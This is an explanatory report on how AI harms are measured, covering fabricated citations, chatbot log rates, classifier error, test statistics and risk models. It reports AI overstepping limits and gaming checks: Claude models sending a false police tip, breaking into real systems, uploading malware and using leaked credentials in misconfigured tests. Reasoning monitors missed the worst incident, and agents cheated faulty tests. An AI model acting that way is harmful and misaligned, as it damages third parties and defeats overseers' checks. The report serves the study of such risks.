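In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which appeared in the country's public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. A missing risk assessment is a management failure that may make harm more likely, but it isn't itself a harm, and many of the unassessed systems may have worked well.

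Errors in government work have become known mainly through individual cases. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report worth A$440,000. An academic had noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The refund does not measure the time officials spent on the report or the effects of any decision that relied on it.

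Public bodies could learn more from complaints and appeals. A department that used AI to help decide benefit claims could compare how often claimants successfully appealed before and after it introduced the AI. The comparison would miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed, and it would work only if the department recorded which decisions involved AI.

### Fabricated references in published research

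Language models sometimes invent references. Researchers can measure this kind of error without surveying anyone, by checking whether each reference in a paper points to a real work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, title or other details.

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and found a match for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items such as websites and to repair badly extracted titles, and looked up whatever remained in Google Scholar.

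Some real references fail even this search, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to AI. For example, if ten references in 1,000 could not be found in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 could not be found in 2025, they would attribute four in 1,000 to AI. The method estimates the increase caused by AI, which almost no other source on AI harm does, but it can't identify which of the 14 references AI invented.

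By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in journal articles from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of working papers in law and the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references across four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports their explanation.

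They regard the estimate as a lower bound because they checked only titles and ignored other errors. The estimate depends on the ordinary failure rate staying the same. If indexes had become slower to add new papers, for example, some of the excess would have nothing to do with AI. A drift of 0.1 percentage points would explain more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. The failure rate was stable from 2020 to late 2022, so there is no particular sign of such a drift.

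A second large study found far fewer cases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the share rose by at least 2 percentage points (one paper in 50) in every collection. Both studies found an increase, but their estimates of how many papers are affected differ by a factor of about nine. Neither proves that AI produced any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which sell fake research, as other possible causes.

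Software that detects fabricated references can make errors larger than the effect it is supposed to measure. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any real object. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter checked the same papers again from their source files. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports that 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated, or 0.14%. The original software had read the references from PDF files and often damaged the identifiers of real papers, so it could not find them. None of the 939 references it had classed as phantoms turned out to be fabricated.

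The software had also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. The improved software still needed human help. Its first pass flagged 49 candidates, of which only five were fabricated, and it missed the other eight fabricated references because their titles resembled those of real works. Similarly, in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, manual checks confirmed 30 of 464 candidates.

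Hand-checked studies also show a rise in fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* found three in the 2025 proceedings of one large conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. It seems that fabricated references are increasing quickly but are still a small share of all references. Estimates of the exact share depend heavily on the method.

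### Harm to knowledge and learning

Retraction counts are a poor measure of how many errors AI has added to research, because a journal retracts a paper only after someone notices a fault and the editors decide to act. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after peer review and editing.

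A fabricated reference may do little damage if the sentence it supports is true, but a lot if the sentence is false and other researchers build on it. Nobody has measured how often each happens. Audits of references also miss AI errors that leave the references intact, such as citing a real paper for a finding it doesn't contain. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references give undeserved credit to scientists who already have plenty. The real scientists named in them had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references.

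The amount of AI-written text is easier to estimate than its effects. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues used changes in how often certain words appeared to estimate that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. This estimate doesn't measure harm, because it counts harmless uses, such as correcting a reviewer's clumsy English, together with uses that may have wronged a paper's authors, such as judging a paper the reviewer hadn't read.

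Universities know even less about harm to learning. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that British universities had recorded nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in the 2023–24 academic year, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier. More than a quarter of the universities that replied did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category, so part of any rise in the coming years may reflect better records.

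Even a complete count of cheating would not measure lost learning. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof until it makes sense may learn more than one who copies the proof from a textbook, yet both may hand in the same answer. To find out how AI affected students' knowledge, a university would have to test them without AI and compare them with similar students who had never used it.

### The three sectors compared

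| | Companies | Public bodies | Universities and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they record AI use? | Partly, and often not the tools that staff build themselves | In public lists in some countries, with large gaps | Seldom, so researchers infer it from the text |
| Do they detect errors? | Unevenly, depending on how closely they monitor | Through audits and individual cases | Outsiders can detect fabricated references, but not most other errors |
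| Do they put a cost on losses? | Yes, in executives' estimates | Rarely | No |
| Do they publish the results? | Only as anonymous survey averages | They publish uses much more often than harm | Papers are public, so others can check the count |

Companies put prices on their errors, which research does not, but outsiders can't verify those errors as they can errors in research. İlter's mistake came to light because a reader could question the published figures and İlter could go back to the papers. Nobody outside EY can check its average of $4.4 million this way, because any records behind the executives' answers are private.

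Estimating the harm done by errors in research would require information that the papers don't contain. Suppose each of the 146,932 fabricated references estimated for 2025 wastes ten minutes for every reader who looks for it. The total is about 24,000 hours if one reader looks for each reference, and 2.4 million hours if 100 readers do. The ten minutes and the numbers of readers are invented, and no survey or audit has measured either.

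## Failure rates in usage logs, model tests and experiments

Companies that run chatbots log how people use them, so unlike outsiders, they can divide the number of problems they find by the number of conversations. Developers also test their models, and researchers run experiments to measure how AI changes what people believe or can do. These sources provide the best available failure rates, although few of the rates measure harm itself.

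### Rates from company logs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. A press report cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

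These figures measure distress among ChatGPT's users, which is different from harm caused by ChatGPT. In any large population some people are suicidal in a given week, and talking to the chatbot may have helped them, hurt them or made no difference. A figure for how often ChatGPT responded badly would be more useful. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't give the rate before the update. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of responses falling short if the old rate was 10%, and 0.35% if it was 1%.

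| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor responses in real use | Fall in failures on a test of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's test scores. For psychosis and mania, for example, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This choice may also exaggerate the improvement, since almost any different model will do better on questions selected because one model got them wrong.

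Even experts do not fully agree on which responses are poor. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of harm. One Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on several scales, including how far Claude's replies could distort the user's view of reality. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received the worst rating on this scale, which covers cases such as confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily.

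Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm in conversations where the potential for harm was at least moderate. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, the user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and often regretted it. The researchers think both figures are probably too low, because they could see only one conversation at a time and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

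People who come to believe something false may not complain either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the ones in which users adopted false beliefs got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that relied on complaints would miss many of these cases. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

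The rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers used Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

### The false-positive problem

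Nobody can read 1.5 million conversations, so developers use classifiers, programs that flag conversations likely to contain a problem. When the problem is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this and compares it to screening for a rare disease.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 contains a certain problem. A classifier catches 90% of these conversations, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99.5% of the others, which is its specificity. In a million conversations, it would give these results:

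| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No problem | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true share, and only about 15% of the flagged conversations contain the problem. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the figure:

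true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%

The correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. Assuming 0.45% instead of 0.5% raises the estimate to 0.16%, and assuming 0.55% lowers it to 0.04%. People would have to check about 76,000 harmless conversations to measure the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

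Having people review a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they read 1,000 and find 153 real cases, the analyst can estimate the number of real cases among all 5,895 to within about 15%. This would not find the 100 cases that the classifier missed, which make up about one in 10,000 of the 994,105 unflagged conversations. Privacy also limits how many conversations people can read. Sharma and colleagues did not view any user's data without permission.

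OpenAI's post estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it doesn't give the classifiers' error rates. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages would produce the same figure even if no user had such symptoms. OpenAI may well have corrected for this, but outsiders can't check, and the company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

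Sharma and colleagues report that their first classification step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and that more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) received the worst rating for distorted reality. If the whole procedure wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors.

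The researchers found some classifier errors when they grouped similar conversations. A classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". The published margin for the 0.048% figure, from 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

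### Failures that developers find late

Having the logs doesn't guarantee that a company will notice a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

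In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about the incident until then, so they could not have included it in any earlier count.

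A more serious series of incidents shows how much the count depends on which records a company searches. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access but were misconfigured. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a later assessment, it said this search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. It came across them in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

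Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is reassuring. But Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the worst incident. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor made the same mistake after reading that reasoning. If monitors can repeat a model's mistakes in this way, some of the most serious failures may also be among the hardest to detect.

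The rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, and neither search gives a rate for ordinary use. The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the second search. The second rate is roughly 3,000 times lower, but about 98% of the transcripts in that search showed no sign of internet access, so Claude probably could not have attacked a real system in them.

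Outsiders have trouble getting even a count of failures. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complained that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model used internally had acted outside the restricted environment Anthropic had authorised it to work in.

### What a test without failures can rule out

Tests let developers look for failures before the public encounters them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The institute had told the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network,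 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Because these conditions were unusual, multiplying the rate by the number of people who use Claude would not give a meaningful estimate of harm.

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a rate of up to three in 10,000. At that upper limit, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

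The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure. This is impractical for most tests, especially tests of AI agents. In the Anthropic incidents, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, the developer has learned little about other questions, and up to about 3% of the questions that people ask could still regularly cause failures.

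Real use can also contain situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as in the four incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how often they would do it on a real network. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

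### Extrapolating from small tests to wide use

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to learn more from a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply once. The paper calls the chance of the dangerous answer the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by repeating the request many times. They can also calculate the probability of a particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which can reveal risks far too small to show up in ordinary testing.

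Much of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to produce a dangerous answer, and a larger set of requests is likely to contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set often rises in a regular pattern as the set grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests produces a dangerous answer one time in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10^4. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will produce a dangerous answer about one time in 460 (10^2.67), and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60 (10^1.78). A developer who made each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

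The general formula for the elicitation probability p of the worst of n requests is:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k depend on the model and the type of request, and Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the example, k is about 0.18. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper end of the distribution of −log(−log p) approaches one of these, the Gumbel.

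They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. Using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the highest ones. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

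They also forecast the chance that a model would give at least one dangerous answer across as many as 500,000 requests. Forecasts based on 1,000 test requests were off by an average factor of about 20. That is a large error for an insurer setting a price, but it may be good enough for a developer deciding whether a failure is likely once a century or every day.

The method assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests in use as in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that this assumption may fail when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new things to do with it. The ten highest probabilities must also come from far enough up the distribution to show its true shape. Someone has to name the dangerous behaviour in advance and have a reliable way to recognise it.

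The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. That is twice as far on a logarithmic scale, though the researchers call it only slightly more, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, especially when they extrapolated further. This error is safer than underestimating the risk.

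### Experiments with people and AI agents

Logs and tests can show what a model does, but they rarely show what would have happened without it. Randomised experiments provide that baseline by comparing people who are given access to AI with people who are not.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the human experts, who included world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. This suggests that much of the AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

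The last experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Few people would call those donations a harm, but a fraudster could use the same ability to steal. The experiment can't show how often that happens.

The results also differ between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models generally persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Claude models were the most persuasive.

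Outside an experiment, a political message has to reach people before it can change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls these two steps "receive" and "accept". Participants in an experiment have already agreed to talk to the chatbot, but most voters have not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot changes the votes of 5% of the people who talk to it, but a campaign can get only 2% of voters to talk to it. The chatbot then changes one vote in 1,000. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and changes the votes of 0.5% of those it reaches changes three in 1,000.

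A similar gap exists in biology, where researchers worry that AI could help untrained people make dangerous biological agents. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who could use language models with novices who had only internet access. On tasks done at a computer, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but this appears to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On one of the tests, the two groups did about equally well.

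Someone who gives better answers at a computer may still fail in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that hands-on studies have been rare, and have usually been short or had ten or fewer participants. It reports the largest public randomised trial on the subject, which compares how novices perform in a physical laboratory with and without AI. A trial like this can measure how much AI improves a skill, and researchers can use the result alongside benchmark scores as an input to risk models. It doesn't show how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how likely they are to succeed at the other steps an attack would require.

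Experiments on AI agents can also test whether failures are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which agents solved programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their code was faulty. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but some cheated by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of an experiment with teams, before they could see any teammate's work.

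The researchers found that the difference came from the wording of the instructions. The teams' instructions had one extra sentence saying, in effect, that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

These results matter because a company may run thousands of copies of an agent with the same instructions. If each agent had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four members of a team would cheat in about one team in 42,000. If a sentence in their shared instructions raised each agent's chance to 30 in 68 (44%), all four would cheat in about one team in 26, even if no agent could see another's work. A developer who tested agents one at a time, with slightly different instructions, could therefore badly underestimate how often many of them will fail together.

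### From a failure to a loss

Unauthorised actions on real websites can do very different amounts of harm. The false murder tip ended up in a spam folder and did little harm beyond taking up police time. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

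Estimating harm from a failure rate also requires knowing how often a failure leads to a loss and how large the loss is. A large chatbot might seriously distort someone's view of reality in 76,000 conversations a day. If one in 1,000 of those conversations led to a loss of $100, the total would be $7,600 a day. If one in ten led to a loss of $10,000, it would be $76 million a day. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but the logs do not contain the information needed to choose between them.

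Sharma and colleagues came closest to observing actual losses, because some users returned to the same conversation and described what had happened. These users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and some reported being blocked or rejected. Nobody knows whether those relationships would have survived if the users had written the messages themselves.

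## Models that trace the steps from AI capability to harm

An AI failure or a dangerous ability usually causes a loss only after a chain of events. Someone has to try something, the attempt has to succeed, and the success has to do damage. A risk model sets out that chain, with a probability or an amount for each step. Researchers can use one to estimate harms that have rarely or never happened, because they may have evidence about the steps even when they have none about the outcome. Engineers developed the approach for nuclear reactors and other machines, and a few research groups have begun to adapt it to AI.

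### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of a reactor's emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an event, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through what might happen next, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail.

As an invented example, suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if a valve fails or if both of its pumps fail. When needed, the valve fails one time in 1,000 and each pump one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the fault tree gives a probability of about 0.0011 that the cooling fails. The event tree combines this with the other steps. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the containment building leaks in one out of ten cases where cooling has failed, the annual probability of a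 radiation leak is:

0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.00000011

That is about once in 9 million years. Nobody could observe such a rate directly, but engineers can test valves and pumps.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one time in 1,000, a fire in the pump room has disabled both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The probability that the cooling fails would then nearly double, to 0.0021, although each pump would be only slightly less reliable.

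### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

American reactor safety originally relied on cautious design and several layers of protection. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a frustrating, decades-long search for the probability of a serious accident. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate in its *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. According to the NRC's *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the study was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment techniques.

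The commission later asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its margins of error were "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study had failed to quantify common-cause failures. It also left out the ability of staff to improvise, as they did at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama when a fire disabled safety systems in 1975. That omission would make the estimated risk too high.

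Lewis and colleagues pointed out that no fault tree or event tree can be complete, so analysts can at most show that whatever they left out probably contributes little. The reviewers were not convinced that this was true of fires and earthquakes, which the study had treated as negligible. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

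Later researchers estimated how large the study's error margins should have been. For deaths soon after an accident, the study had given its probabilities to within a factor of five. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, put the factor at 20. For an estimate of one in a million a year, that widens the range from between one in 5 million and one in 200,000 to between one in 20 million and one in 50,000. Science Applications, Inc. concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the average risk in the study was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

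The study did better at identifying the sources of risk. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research priorities did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a stuck valve and operator errors turned a minor fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania into a partial meltdown. The accident suggests that a model can rank dangers usefully even when its probabilities are unreliable, though one accident can't validate a risk model.

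### SaferAI's six steps

Ziosi and colleagues say risk modelling for advanced AI is at an early stage compared with risk modelling in older safety-critical industries. One of the most detailed attempts comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed mainly on cyberattacks.

The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they drop the implausible ones and favour attacks that were common in the past or that AI seems likely to make worse.

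They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each successful attempt does. To estimate the probability of success, they list the stages an attacker has to complete, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They estimate the probability of completing each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before, then multiply these probabilities together. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 55% chance of completing each one, the whole attack has about a 5% chance of succeeding.

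The third step is to estimate the baseline for each factor. The researchers use past attack rates and case studies, and ask a specialist to review the figures. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was only one test with one reviewer.

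Next, SaferAI chooses indicators, which are measurements of what an AI system can do. It uses benchmark scores because controlled trials with people, though more informative, are expensive and soon out of date. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on every new model.

In the fifth step, experts translate the indicators into uplift. For each factor, the researchers ask what its value would be if a particular task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them, following a version of the Delphi procedure. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, one scenario requires 50 estimates from each expert, which can take up to a month of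 part-time work.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get the expected annual damage. It repeats this thousands of times, and the results form a distribution. If the inputs are right, the researchers can then make statements such as "there is a 90% chance that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

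### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented, but the calculation has the same form as SaferAI's.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $96 million | 4.8 |

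The uplift is $76 million a year. No single factor doubles, but the expected damage rises almost fivefold because the increases multiply. Increases also multiply within the chance of success. If AI raised the probability of completing each of five stages from 55% to 60%, the whole attack would succeed 7.8% of the time instead of 5%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so they can show how much each factor contributed:

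share of the increase = log(ratio for the factor) / log(4.8)

SaferAI divides the uplift among four factors to show which matter most. The number of attackers and the chance of success each account for 30% of it, the number of attempts for 26% and the damage per success for 14%.

The $96 million is an average, and the simulation shows how uncertain the experts are about that average, not how much damage an unusually bad year could bring. Suppose most successful attacks cost $1.5 million but one in 1,000 costs $1 billion. The average would still be $2.5 million. With about 38 successful attacks a year, the annual damage would usually be around $58 million, but in about one year out of 27 it would exceed $1 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling the most extreme losses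 separately.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compares expected annual losses at three levels of AI ability: the baseline, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks it uses.

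With the AI of October 2025, expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. With the hypothetical AI, they were higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase across all the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The uncertainty also grew with AI ability in almost every scenario. For each scenario, the researchers report an interval containing the middle half of the simulated results. In the only scenario that human experts estimated, ransomware attacks on small firms, the average increase was above the top of this interval. A minority of very high results raised the average so much that more than three-quarters of the results were below it.

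The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates, answering as five invented experts. They also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large as Claude's. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low. But nobody has measured the true values, so the human experts may have been wrong.

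In the two remaining scenarios, which were espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. Claude's stated reason was that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in the shape of the estimates. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the average from three values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

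Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million, with an average of $6.5 million. If Claude keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $4 million, the average drops to about $2.2 million. Expected damage falls by two-thirds, even though the estimate for a typical attack hasn't changed. Claude's actual ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, so at least part of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact.

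Another weakness is that both benchmarks consist of technical hacking tasks, and neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing. Yet phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025. The researchers also left out any improvement in defences because they thought attackers were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

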